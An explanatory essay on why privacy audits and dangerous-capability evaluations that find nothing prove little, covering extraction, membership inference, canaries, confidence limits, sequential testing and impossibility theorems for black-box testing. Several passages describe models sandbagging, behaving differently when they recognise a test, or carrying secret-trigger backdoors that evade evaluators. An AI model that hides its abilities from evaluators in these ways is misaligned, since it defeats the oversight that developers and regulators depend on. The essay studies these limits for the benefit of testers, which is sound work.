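# What it means when privacy audits and AI capability tests find nothing

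## What is being searched for, and why a failed search is ambiguous

Privacy audits and capability evaluations are tests that researchers run on trained AI models. A privacy auditor attacks a model to see what it reveals about its training data. A capability evaluator tests what a model can do, especially whether it could help someone do serious harm. When either test finds nothing, the model may lack the information or ability, or the tester may have searched too little or in the wrong way.

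In *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026) audited a model trained on the histories of 228,508 patients to continue a patient's electronic health record (EHR) from any point. For one test, they chose patients diagnosed with depression. They prompted the model with the shortest opening of each record that was unique to that patient and did not yet mention the diagnosis, then generated 20 continuations. They did the same for patients whose records were not in the training data. Because depression is common, the model will often produce the diagnosis without having memorised it, so only a higher rate among the training patients would suggest a leak. Stibbe and colleagues warn that finding no such difference would not rule out memorisation, because the short prompts contain little clinical context and the diagnosis may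 come later in the record than the continuations reach.

Suppose an evaluator gives a model a set of "capture-the-flag" tasks, in which the solver must break into a deliberately vulnerable program to read a hidden string, and the model solves none of them. The tasks may be beyond the model's skill, but a clumsy prompt or a crashed tool would also leave every task unsolved. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), a risk report that uses such tasks, presents its charts of solved challenges as showing the boundaries of current agents' capabilities. *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (2026), a study of how AI agents exploit software flaws, separates failed attempts from judgements about limits. When it labels summaries of the agents' work, it counts a judgement that some capability cannot be achieved, but not a report that one approach failed.

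### How a model produces text

A language model is a large collection of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for computing with them. Training adjusts the weights until the model predicts its training text well. The model processes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. Given some text, called the prompt, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Lemley and Cooper (2026) explain in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* that the weights do not hold the training documents the way a database would, and that even the people who build models usually cannot locate a given piece of information in them.

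To get text out, one also needs a decoding procedure, a rule for choosing tokens from those probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the likeliest token, so the same prompt gives the same output. Sampling draws tokens at random according to their probabilities, so the output varies from run to run. The probability that sampling produces a particular continuation y₁, y₂, …, yₙ after a prompt p is a product:

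q(y | p) = q(y₁ | p) × q(y₂ | p, y₁) × … × q(yₙ | p, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Multiplying token probabilities makes a long passage unlikely to be sampled in full, even when each token is likely. If each of 50 tokens has probability 0.9, sampling reproduces the whole passage about once in 200 runs, while greedy decoding reproduces it every time. Sampling can also succeed where greedy decoding fails. If 49 of the tokens have probability 0.98 and the remaining one has probability 0.4, but a different token at that position has probability 0.5, greedy decoding never produces the passage, while sampling produces it in about one run out of seven. An auditor who tried only one decoding method could therefore miss a passage that the other would have found in the same model.

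### What privacy auditors look for

Memorisation is a property of a model's weights. Loosely, a model has memorised a training passage when it puts unusually high probability on that specific passage because of its training. Every language model must in some sense memorise how words are spelled, so *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), an early demonstration that extraction attacks work in practice, restricts the term to memorisation that people would consider unintended.

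Extraction means getting the model to reproduce memorised text. *Synthetic EHR Generators Should Be Audited Like LLMs* (2026) applies a widely used definition to patient records. A string s is extractable with k tokens of context if there is a k-token string p such that p followed by s occurs in the training data, and the model, given p, produces s under greedy decoding. Here, p is the earlier part of a patient's history and s is either what follows or a single sensitive entry. The definition fixes both the kind of prompt and the decoding procedure, so the model may still reproduce a passage that fails it if either is changed. Lemley and Cooper write that successful extraction is evidence of memorisation, but failed extraction does not imply that no memorisation took place.

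Membership inference has the more modest aim of determining whether a record the attacker already holds was in the training data. This can still be harmful. If a model's training set consists of people with a certain disease, learning that someone's record was in it probably reveals that the person has the disease, as *Advancing Differential Privacy* (Cummings, Desfontaines and colleagues, 2024) points out. A simple attack measures how badly the model predicts the record and guesses "member" when the error is low. However, some records are easy for any model to predict, as *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) explains. Stronger attacks correct for this by training other models for comparison.

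Two rates describe how well such an attack works. The true-positive rate is the share of members it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-members it flags. Suppose an attack is tested on 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, and flags 50 of the members and one non-member. Its overall accuracy is about 52%, barely better than a coin toss, but 50 of the 51 people it flags are members. Auditors therefore report the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%. *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (2025) adds that this measure fits the European data-protection test of whether someone is "reasonably likely" to be singled out, because it concentrates on the people an attacker can identify with confidence.

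Auditors can also insert a canary, which is an artificial record or part of one, into the training data and then look for it. Stibbe and colleagues trained a separate model in which every patient's record ended with a randomly chosen label, A or B, and then measured how strongly the model favoured the right label given the rest of the record. A patient's medical history can't predict a random label, so a model can beat chance on the training patients only if it has memorised something about them.

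### What capability evaluators look for

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could do something seriously harmful. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda, lists knowledge useful for cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear attacks, along with psychological manipulation and the ability to operate autonomously. A model's reply to a plain question is a poor guide to what it could do, because a determined user will try other approaches too.

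Evaluators therefore rely on elicitation, which is any procedure meant to bring out what a model can do. The AI Security Institute, the British government's body for testing advanced AI, lists several techniques used after training in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*: writing prompts that break a task into steps, giving the model access to a command line or the internet, sampling many answers and keeping the best, and having several copies of the model criticise one another. Evaluators may also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples of the task. Under-elicitation occurs when the procedure is too weak and the score falls below the model's real ability.

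### The most that any search could find

The auditor and the evaluator are both after a maximum. Let A be the set of all procedures that stay within some limit of money, skill and access, and let r(a) be what procedure a recovers, such as the number of patient records it extracts or the share of hacking tasks it solves. The quantity of interest is

R = the largest r(a) over all procedures a in A.

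Nobody can try everything in A, so the tester tries a smaller set T. R_T is the largest r(a) over the procedures in T. Because T is part of A, R_T is a lower bound on R, meaning that R is at least as large as R_T. The tester cannot tell from the result alone how far R is above R_T. The tester also has only an estimate of R_T, because each procedure gets a limited number of runs.

One working procedure is enough to show that a model can leak a record or carry out a certain attack. Showing that it cannot requires an upper bound on R that holds for every procedure in A, including those nobody has thought of yet. Privacy researchers can get this kind of bound from differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that no single record can change the model's output distribution by more than a small amount. Cummings and colleagues say that without this guarantee, the failure of attacks is necessary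 for privacy but not sufficient, because a better attack may appear later. The problem is worse for capabilities. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have elicited a model's best performance, and that testing alone therefore cannot produce an upper bound.

A single success proves that the memorized text or capability is present only if the success is genuine. A model told to repeat a sentence will repeat it whether or not the sentence was in its training data. *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) therefore requires a comparison in which the model must generate the training passage with a probability too high to explain by the predictability of similar text it never saw. Solving a hacking task likewise proves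 little if the answer was in an unprotected file. Checking that a success is genuine is an ordinary, finite task, unlike checking every possible procedure.

Much also depends on where the limit of A is set. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2024), which brings together the EU's data-protection authorities, sets it at "all the means reasonably likely to be used" to identify someone. This standard accounts for the cost and time involved, the available technology and the context of release, so a model open to the public may need tougher testing than one that only employees can reach. For misuse of capabilities, the EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI, 2025) commits developers who sign it to eliciting capabilities at least as well as the relevant misusers can. Barnett and Thiergart add that no limit based on human abilities helps when a system acts on its own,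 because it might use abilities that no evaluator managed to bring out.

### Four explanations for finding nothing

The simplest explanation for a failed search is that the thing is absent. A model cannot memorise a passage if neither it nor a near-copy was in the training data, so a developer with complete training logs can sometimes confirm absence without attacking the model. If the record was in the data, the auditor needs indirect evidence that the model did not memorise it. The most useful evidence is a demonstration that the same search succeeds when there is something to find. Stibbe and colleagues ran their canary test on a second model, which they had overtrained on only 1,000 patients so that it would memorise them. Such a positive control can reveal a broken test, but it shows only that the test detects strong memorisation. Training logs do not record which abilities a model has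 acquired. An evaluator might argue that an ability is absent because the model also fails at its component skills, but Barnett and Thiergart object that a model may pick up a missing component from material in its prompt.

The thing may also be present but appear too rarely for the sample taken. If a model completes an attack once in 10,000 attempts, an evaluator who allows ten attempts will almost certainly see nothing. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) criticizes audits on these grounds when they run an AI agent only once per task and so miss damage that occurs only in some runs. The obvious remedy is more runs, but for a fixed passage of text it is better to compute the passage's probability directly, using the product given earlier, which anybody with access to the model's probabilities can do. This doesn't work for a hacking task, because countless different sequences of actions could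 solve it.

More sampling does not help when the procedure is the wrong one. A model can pass a test for word-for-word reproduction of a doctor's note and still reveal the patient's diagnosis in other words, which is why *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026) measures disclosure of the diagnosis separately from copying. In capability tests, the fault is often as ordinary as a software bug or a refusal that artificially lowers the score, and the *Code of Practice for GPAI* calls for enough engineering time to find these. Reading the transcripts will catch many of them. Further evidence about whether the procedure was at fault has to come from trying different kinds of procedure and seeing whether the result changes.

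Finally, a model may have the memorised text or ability that testers are looking for but not show it. Commercial products often filter outputs, so users may never see a passage that the model has memorised. Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests. A model may also perform below its real ability on a test, either because it was trained to or by its own choice, which researchers call sandbagging. To recognise these cases, testers need access to the weights, a version without the safety training, or permission to fine-tune the model. If the missing ability appears after a little further training, too little to have taught it from scratch, the model probably already had it, though it is hard to judge how much training is too little.

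More than one of these explanations can be true at once. A filtered model may also have memorised a record only weakly, in which case an auditor who removed the filter could still miss the record because the model rarely produces it.

### Who depends on the answer

Developers use the results to decide whether to release a model, and with what protections. If a search finds nothing and they wrongly conclude that there is nothing to find, they may release a model that leaks patients' records, or guard a dangerous one too lightly. Once they have published the weights for download, they cannot take them back. Overestimating the risk can also do harm. Training with differential privacy usually makes a model less accurate, so a hospital that uses it to prevent a leak that would never have happened ends up with a worse clinical tool. A developer who overestimates a model's hacking ability may withhold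 it from the people who defend networks.

Regulators mostly see a developer's account of the tests and must decide how much it proves. The EDPB tells data-protection authorities that passing tests against well-known, state-of-the-art attacks is evidence only that a model resists those attacks. A developer who claims that a model is anonymous must show that the likelihood of obtaining anyone's personal data from it by reasonable means is insignificant. If an authority cannot confirm that the protective measures were effective, it may find that the developer has failed its duty to demonstrate compliance. Accepting weak tests leaves the public exposed, but developers have little reason to run good tests if authorities accept none.

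People whose data was used in training are in the weakest position, because they usually have neither the weights nor the training logs. A patient cannot tell whether an auditor's failed attack means their record is safe. Authors have a related problem in court. Lemley and Cooper expect copyright law to treat a model as containing a copy of a book only if the book is straightforward to extract, so an author's case would depend partly on how good the available extraction methods are.

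## What probability and learning theory allow a failed search to show

Medical statisticians faced this ambiguity long before AI evaluators did. Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, objected to calling a clinical trial "negative" when it finds no statistically significant difference between two treatments, because such trials are often too small to detect one. In one of their examples, investigators compared two treatments for bleeding veins in 100 patients, although by the calculation in their own report they needed 1,800. The trial had a 5% chance of detecting a difference large enough to matter. The investigators found no significant difference and concluded that the treatments were equally effective, even though their data were compatible with cure rates up to 20 percentage points apart.

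Mistakes like this can be deadly. Only five of 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after a heart attack found a significant benefit, but together the trials showed that the drugs cut deaths by 22%. Altman and Bland blame the many inconclusive results for a long delay before doctors appreciated the treatment. *Statistical significance and its critics* notes that a test may have little chance of producing a significant result even when a real effect exists.

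But the slogan in Altman and Bland's title is false if taken literally. Under the law of likelihood, an observation favours whichever hypothesis made it more probable. Any search worth running is more likely to succeed when the thing is present than when it is absent, so it is more likely to fail when the thing is absent. Each failure is therefore some evidence of absence, though the amount may be tiny, as it was in the trial with 100 patients.

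### How far a failure should lower the probability

Bayes' rule gives the amount. Let π be the probability, before the search, that a model has some ability. Let d be the search's detection power, the probability that it finds the ability if the model has it. If the search never raises a false alarm, then

P(present | failure) = π(1 − d) / [π(1 − d) + (1 − π)]

Suppose 300 of 1,000 models have the ability, and a search has a power of 0.9. The search finds the ability in 270 models and misses it in 30. It also finds nothing in the 700 models that lack it. So 30 of the 730 models with a clean result, about 4%, have the ability. With a power of 0.3, the search misses the ability in 210 models, and the share rises to 210 out of 910, or about 23%. That is close to the 30% of all models that have the ability, so an evaluator learns little from a clean result when the search is this weak.

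The conclusion also depends on the starting probability. If a slightly weaker predecessor already had the ability, an evaluator might reasonably start with a 90% probability that the new model has it too. A failed search with a power of 0.9 would then lower that probability only to 47%.

A failed search with power d multiplies the odds of presence by 1 − d. If searches are independent, these factors multiply, so seven failures with a power of 0.3 lower the odds slightly more than one failure with a power of 0.9. Searches are independent in this sense only if missing a target that is present doesn't make the next search more likely to miss it too. For example, seven runs with the same broken tool lower the odds no more than one run does.

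Real searches do raise false alarms. If f is the probability of one, the multiplier becomes (1 − d)/(1 − f). Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses this ratio to show that a high success rate does not make an attack informative. If a red-team campaign, an organised attempt to provoke harmful output, succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, a single failure cuts the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. If the campaign instead succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, five independent failures cut the odds by less than a factor of eight.

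All of this requires a value for d, which Kaur proposes estimating by counting how often the procedure succeeds on a positive control, here a model known to have the capability. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such models but almost none report the success rate, and without it nobody can judge how much a failed search shows. Even a measured rate may overstate d, because the control may be an easier case than the target, as Stibbe and colleagues' overtrained model was. The evaluator will also overestimate the search's power against the target if the target, unlike the control, behaves differently when it recognises a test.

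### What zero successes can rule out

So far the ability has been either present or absent. In practice a model often succeeds at some rate p per attempt, and the evaluator wants to know how high p could be. If n attempts are independent, the probability that all of them fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The exact (Clopper–Pearson) 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

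If n independent attempts with the same chance of success all fail, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). If the true rate were higher, n attempts would produce at least one success more than 95% of the time. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so the limit is close to 3/n when n is large. Hanley and Lippman-Hand formalised this "rule of three" in 1983. The exact limit is 2.95% after 100 failures, where the rule gives 3%, and 26% after ten failures, where the rule gives 30%. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% with 95% confidence takes 2,995 attempts without a success.

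The 95% means that if evaluators always calculated limits this way, at least 95% of the limits would be at or above the true rate. It is not the probability that this model's rate is below its limit, because that probability also depends on what the evaluator had reason to believe before the test.

The calculation also treats the trials as a small sample from an unlimited supply. When the supply is finite and the tester has checked nearly all of it, finding nothing is stronger evidence. *Missing data as data* compares a city where 99% of residents report no burglaries with one where only 10% do. Similarly, an auditor who attacks every record in a training set leaves none untested, although the attack may have missed some of the records it was tried on.

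A success rate too low to show up in testing can still matter once many people use the model. If each use succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n uses is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, and n is far larger in deployment than in any test.

| Success rate per attempt | Chance that 100 trials all fail | Chance that 1,000 trials all fail | Expected successes in a million uses |
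|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 100 |
| 0.001% | 99.9% | 99% | 10 |

An evaluator who runs 1,000 trials will probably miss a behaviour that occurs about 100 times in a million uses. Attackers can also retry. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A success is useful to them if they can recognise it.

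These figures assume independent trials, and evaluators often have fewer of those than they think. Test authors tend to write many prompts from one template, and a model that refuses one is likely to refuse the rest. The usual correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ measures how strongly results from the same template agree. With ten prompts per template and ρ = 0.1, a benchmark of 520 prompts is about as informative as 274 independent ones. Kaur adds that an expert who sends a model a hundred messages, adapting each to the last reply, has run one trial. A second trial would need a fresh start, with a different operator or random seed.

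### Testing for absence against a threshold

An ordinary significance test checks whether the data contradict the assumption that there is no effect. It can never support that assumption, as Halsey (2025) explains to biologists in *Saying 'no' with confidence*. For researchers who want to argue that an effect is absent, Halsey recommends equivalence tests and confidence intervals, which can show that any effect is too small to matter, and likelihood ratios and Bayes factors, which compare "no effect" directly with an alternative.

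*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, by Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, applies this approach to AI evaluation. It requires a threshold p₀, set by policy, which is the success rate at which the capability would be unacceptable. The evaluator starts by assuming that the model's success rate is at least p₀, and concludes that it is lower only if a rate of p₀ would have been unlikely to produce so few successes. This puts the burden of proof on the claim that the capability is absent. With no successes and a 5% error rate, the evaluator can conclude that the rate is below p₀ when (1 − p₀)ⁿ is at most 0.05, which is the same condition as the upper limit above.

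Such a test can also fail a model whose true rate is below the threshold. Suppose p₀ is 0.1%, and the evaluator runs the minimum 2,995 trials and demands zero successes. A model with a true rate of 0.01%, a tenth of the threshold, still has a 26% chance of producing at least one success and failing. If the evaluator instead runs about 4,740 trials and allows one success, the error rate is still 5%, but the same model now passes 92% of the time. An evaluator who plans only for the minimum number of trials may therefore be unable to show that a model is below the threshold, even when its true rate is much lower.

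Bukkapatnam and Karuturi reduce the number of trials needed with sequential testing, in which the evaluator checks the evidence after every trial and stops once it is strong enough. They use the sequential probability ratio test, devised by the statistician Abraham Wald. After each trial, the evaluator divides the probability of the results so far under an acceptable rate p₁ by their probability under p₀. Let α be the tolerated chance of wrongly declaring the capability absent, and β the tolerated chance of wrongly declaring it present. *Statistical Model Checking* (2010) gives the stopping limits for Wald's test. The evaluator declares the capability absent when the ratio rises to (1 − β)/α, and present when it falls to β/(1 − α).

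For example, suppose p₀ is 1%, p₁ is 0.1%, and both error rates are 5%. The evaluator can declare absence after 326 failures in a row, while a fixed-size test with the same error rates needs 628 trials. Each success divides the ratio by ten, and offsetting it takes about 255 more failures. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report that sequential testing needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent.

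Testing for many capabilities at once also raises the chance of wrongly declaring at least one absent. If a model has ten capabilities, each exactly at its threshold, ten independent tests with 5% error rates have a 40% chance of making this mistake. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error by the number of tests. Each of the ten tests then has an error rate of 0.5%, and ruling out a success rate of 0.1% takes 5,296 trials without a success instead of 2,995. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also derive a less strict correction based on Simes's method, which considers the results in order of strength.

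An analysis that applied these tools to published data found that several widely cited evaluations reporting negative findings had too little statistical power for the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims. The tests could easily have found nothing even if the models had the capabilities, though this doesn't show that they did. A rough check is to divide three by the number of trials. After fifty failures and no successes, the true success rate could still be nearly 6%, which is not very reassuring if the policy concerns attacks that need to work only once.

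The strength of evidence needed depends on the consequences of being wrong. Kaur considers a regulator who thinks releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and who starts from even odds that the model is unsafe. To justify release, a clean result must cut those odds by a factor of 100. If "unsafe" means a harm rate of 1% and "acceptable" means half that, 915 harmless responses are enough. If the rates are 0.01% and 0.005%, the test needs 92,097. With 100,000 independent prompts, and the acceptable rate still half the unsafe one, a clean result cannot even halve the odds once the unsafe rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur concludes that for harms this rare, evaluators should stop asking for bigger benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence.

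### Testing while capabilities grow

Developers keep releasing stronger models, so evaluators also need to know how late they might notice a dangerous capability. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, model this by placing AI systems on a single scale of danger. Evaluators estimate a system's level from the highest level that any test detects, which is a lower bound. A function r(y) describes how sensitive the tests are at each level y. If the system has really reached level Y, the probability that the tests miss its crossing of a threshold y* is

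P(miss) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y* to Y.

As the system moves further past the threshold, evaluators get more chances to notice the crossing, if they have tests for those higher levels. In one scenario, the scale runs from 0 to 10, the threshold is at 5, and the sensitivity r is constant at 0.5. The chance that evaluators still haven't noticed the crossing when the system reaches 10 is exp(−2.5), or about 8%. Bova and colleagues then lower the sensitivity to 0.1 above level 6, as if evaluators had run out of resources to build harder tests, and the chance of a miss rises to about 40%. When they move the threshold into the poorly tested range, the chance of a miss exceeds 80%, even for a test programme that is four times as sensitive at lower levels.

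The numbers are illustrative, and nobody knows the real shape of r(y). The model also assumes that danger can be measured on one scale and that tests never raise false alarms. Its practical lesson is still fairly robust. Evaluators who build no tests beyond the threshold depend on catching the system just as it crosses, whereas harder tests give them more chances to catch it later. But if they concentrate only on the hardest tests, they lose track of how close a weaker system is to the threshold.

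### Errors that more trials do not fix

All the limits above apply to the success rate of one procedure on one distribution of tasks. Running more trials shrinks sampling error, which is the gap between that rate and the observed rate, but doesn't change search error, which is the gap between what this procedure recovers (R_T in the previous section) and what the best available procedure would recover (R).

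Suppose the evaluator starts with a 30% probability that a model has an ability, and thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the procedure could never bring it out, perhaps because the model needs a tool that the test does not provide. If the procedure can work, enough trials will almost certainly reveal the ability. However many trials fail, the probability that the model has the ability never drops below

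(0.3 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7) ≈ 8%.

To get lower, the evaluator has to reduce the one-in-five chance, by running a positive control or trying a different kind of procedure. Reporting a tight confidence limit without addressing the strength of the procedure deals only with the easier part of the problem.

If a model gives no harmful responses to a set of test prompts, that puts no upper limit on its rate of harmful responses in real use unless something links the two, since all the harmful responses could be to prompts the test leaves out. Kaur compared prompts from two public safety benchmarks with 9,089 real queries from chatbot users. By two measures of text similarity, the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the users' queries. Some difference is expected, because safety benchmarks are supposed to imitate attackers. It is unknown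 whether they resemble real attacks, because no large public collection of real attacks exists.

### What the impossibility theorems prove

Several theorems show that no method of black-box testing, in which the tester sees only inputs and outputs, can avoid search error for every possible model, however well the tester chooses the questions.

*Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026) begins with a case where testing works. An evaluator can estimate a model's average performance on a known distribution of tasks by drawing tasks at random and averaging the scores. About 740 tasks are enough to get within five percentage points with 95% confidence, regardless of the model's internals. The number of tests may have to grow in proportion to the number of settings in which the model will be used. If the settings overlap enough, the evaluator can use one shared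 sample for all of them, reweighting each result by how common that task is in each setting.

The paper's negative result concerns claims about every task, such as "this model never fails" or "no input brings out this behaviour". It uses a function that takes n binary digits as input and outputs 1 where the behaviour occurs and 0 elsewhere. The function either never outputs 1 or does so only on a short run of consecutive inputs at a random position. The tester cannot tell these two cases apart unless a query lands in that run. With 40 binary digits there are about 1.1 trillion inputs. If the behaviour occurs on 1,001 of them, a million queries have less than a 0.1% chance of hitting one. Choosing queries cleverly does not help, because every query outside the run returns 0, however close it is. A small circuit can produce the behaviour by checking whether the input lies between two numbers,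 so knowing that the model is simple does not help either.

An average over random inputs would be almost perfectly accurate here, since the behaviour occurs on only about one input in a billion. The theorem matters when someone can find the bad inputs on purpose, or when they become common after release. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) studies the second case, in which a model behaves safely except in a certain context that appears in a fraction ε of test inputs but a larger fraction δ of inputs in real use. For example, a company might test a self-driving car where it rarely snows, then sell it where it snows often.

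Let L be the difference in average harm, on a scale from 0 to 1, between the unsafe context and all others. For an evaluator who draws m random test inputs, Srivastava proves that any method of estimating risk in real use has, for either the safe or the unsafe model, an average error of at least

(δL/4)(1 − ε)^m.

If the context appears in one in 10,000 test inputs and half of real inputs, and L = 1, then the average error after 1,000 tests is at least 11 percentage points. This lower bound shrinks as the number of tests grows beyond 1/ε, which is 10,000 here, because by then the evaluator has probably encountered the context.

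Evaluators who choose their inputs adaptively are harder to defeat. Srivastava's bound for them is only (εL/4)(1 − mε), which is tiny when ε is tiny. The proof scatters the unsafe inputs at random, so on average they are equally rare in testing and in real use. To make them rare in adaptive testing but common afterwards, Srivastava has to assume that whoever deploys the model holds a cryptographic secret. The model misbehaves only when one part of the input matches another part through a function that is hard to invert. Someone with the secret can produce matching inputs at will, but an evaluator without it has essentially no chance of finding one. The construction would fail if the evaluator could compute the function in the forward direction, because finding a match would then be easy.

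Access to the model's internals could solve this problem. Srivastava supposes that the evaluator has a probe, a detector that reads the model's internal activity and signals when the model is in the unsafe context. A probe that is right 90% of the time in either context could estimate the risk to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, from about 62,000 samples of real use and as many test samples. But the evaluator has to know how accurate the probe is, and measuring how often it catches the unsafe context requires examples of that context, which don't exist for a behaviour nobody has yet observed.

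*Property Testing for Differential Privacy* (Gilbert and McMillan, 2018) similarly shows that no finite number of runs is enough to tell whether an algorithm satisfies pure ε-differential privacy or clearly violates it, if the tester knows nothing about the algorithm's workings. An algorithm satisfies this definition if, for any two datasets that differ in one record, no set of outputs is more than e^ε times as probable with one dataset as with the other. (This ε is a privacy parameter, unrelated to Srivastava's.)

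The impossibility proof relies on an output so rare that the tester will probably never see it. On one dataset, the algorithm produces this output with probability e^(−A−ε). On the neighbouring dataset, a private version produces it with probability e^(−A), exactly e^ε times as often. A version that violates the guarantee produces it with probability e^(−2A), so the probabilities on the two datasets differ by a factor of e^(A−ε). Telling the two versions apart takes at least on the order of e^A/A runs, and A can be arbitrarily large. *On the (Im)Possibility of Estimating Various Notions of Differential Privacy* (2022) extends the result to procedures that only try to disprove the guarantee.

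A weaker definition, approximate differential privacy, allows the guarantee to fail with a small probability δ. This δ is unrelated to Srivastava's. The weaker definition makes finite testing possible, but testing at a precision comparable to δ takes on the order of 1/δ² runs per dataset. For a typical δ of 10⁻⁸, that is 10¹⁶ runs. If the algorithm trains a model, each run means training a new one, so an auditor limited to one training run cannot test at that precision.

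Gilbert and McMillan also prove that checking a privacy guarantee is at least as hard as breaking it. If a certain number of runs is enough to check the guarantee, the same number is enough to tell apart some pair of neighbouring datasets whenever an algorithm clearly violates it. Strong guarantees are the hardest to check from outside, because they are meant to make datasets very hard to tell apart. The developer can reduce the number of runs needed, sometimes greatly, by disclosing a description of the algorithm. This helps even if the description is untrusted, because checking it is easier than working everything out from scratch.

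### Why ordinary models may be easier to test

Each of these theorems shows that no single test works for every model or algorithm in some class. To prove this, one only has to construct a model or algorithm that defeats the test. Gilbert and McMillan allow for a dishonest owner, and say that a feasible number of runs may be enough when the algorithm is known and trusted. None of the theorems estimates how often developers produce systems that defeat a test.

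Testing is much easier when a model's behaviour on one input reveals something about its behaviour on others. Wu and colleagues illustrate this with parity functions, which check whether the number of 1s in chosen positions of the input is odd or even. Two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs. If a model is known to compute some parity function, 20 random tests will detect a wrong one with a probability of more than 99.9999%. This holds even if there are as many possible inputs as in the example with the hidden run, because a wrong parity function can't be wrong on only a few of them.

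Models trained in the usual way probably lie somewhere between these extremes. A model that has learned from many examples to exploit one type of software flaw can usually do so in more than one program, so a varied set of tasks has a good chance of revealing the skill. Nothing in ordinary training favors confining a skill to a thousand arbitrary inputs out of a trillion. But ordinary training can easily produce a model that behaves badly in contexts the testers neglected, as in the example of the car in the snow. Testers can remedy this by testing in snow, once someone has thought of it.

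The worst cases are more realistic when somebody wants the search to fail. A developer or an intruder can train a model to respond to a secret phrase, and a model that can detect tests might perform below its ability on them. Suppose an evaluator assigns a 29% probability to an ability that ordinary tests would find, 1% to a hidden ability that they could never find, and 70% to no ability. If flawless ordinary tests find nothing, they rule out the first case. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a hidden ability then rises from 1% to 1.4%, and more tests of the same kind will not lower it.

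## Privacy audits with planted training records

Privacy auditors have two advantages over an evaluator testing for a hidden ability. They can plant the records they look for, so they know which of those records were in the training data. And if the developer trained the model with differential privacy, there is a proven limit on how much the model can reveal about any one record. An auditor who finds little can compare the result with that limit.

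### What differential privacy promises

A training algorithm M takes a dataset and returns a model, with some randomness along the way. It satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one record, and any set S of possible outputs,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ.

S can be any outcome, such as "the model predicts this patient's record unusually well". If δ is zero and ε = 0.1, adding a patient's record to the training data can make any outcome at most about 1.1 times as likely. With ε = 8, the limit is nearly 3,000 times. A nonzero δ, often around 10⁻⁵, allows rare outcomes to exceed these limits.

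Differential privacy's guarantee covers every attack, even by someone who knows every other record. It covers extraction as well as membership inference. *Debugging Differential Privacy* (Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues, 2022) points out that an attacker who cannot tell whether a record was in the data cannot extract it. But differential privacy does not stop a model from learning general facts. If the other patients' records show that a certain drug is nearly always given for heart failure, the model can reveal the likely diagnosis of anyone who takes it, whether or not that person's record was in the training data.

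Most developers who want this guarantee use DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent). Ordinary training takes a small batch of examples, computes each example's gradient (the change to the weights that would best reduce the model's error on that example), and adjusts the weights accordingly. Before this adjustment, DP-SGD shrinks any gradient that exceeds a set length, then adds random noise to the total to hide the contribution of any single example. Developers can then prove a value of ε by adding up the privacy lost over all the training steps.

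The proof gives an upper bound on ε and an audit gives a lower bound. The true value, which is the smallest ε for which the inequality holds at a given δ, lies between them if the proof is correct, the code does what the proof describes and the auditor's statistics are sound. Researchers have found real cases of each assumption failing.

### From guesses to a lower bound

The auditor picks a dataset and a canary. In each trial, the auditor flips a coin to decide whether to add the canary, trains a model from scratch and computes a score, usually the model's error on the canary. If the error is below a chosen threshold, the auditor guesses that the canary was included. After many trials, the auditor converts the counts of right and wrong guesses into a value of ε. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026), a study of software libraries for differential privacy, describes this general procedure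 and calls the result an "empirical privacy lower bound".

The conversion follows directly from the definition. Let S be the set of models for which the auditor guesses "included". The probability that a model falls in S is the attack's true-positive rate (TPR) if training included the canary, and its false-positive rate (FPR) if not. The definition requires TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ, and rearranging gives

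ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR).

The same reasoning applied to guesses of "not included" gives a second bound, ln((TNR − δ) / FNR), where TNR and FNR are the true-negative and false-negative rates. The auditor can report the larger bound.

The auditor estimates these rates from a limited number of trials. Tramèr and colleagues show how this can mislead, using the example of an attack that flags a single model and happens to be right. Its observed false-positive rate is zero, so the formula gives an infinite ε from one correct guess. Auditors therefore use a lower confidence limit for the TPR and an upper one for the FPR, usually the exact limits from the previous section.

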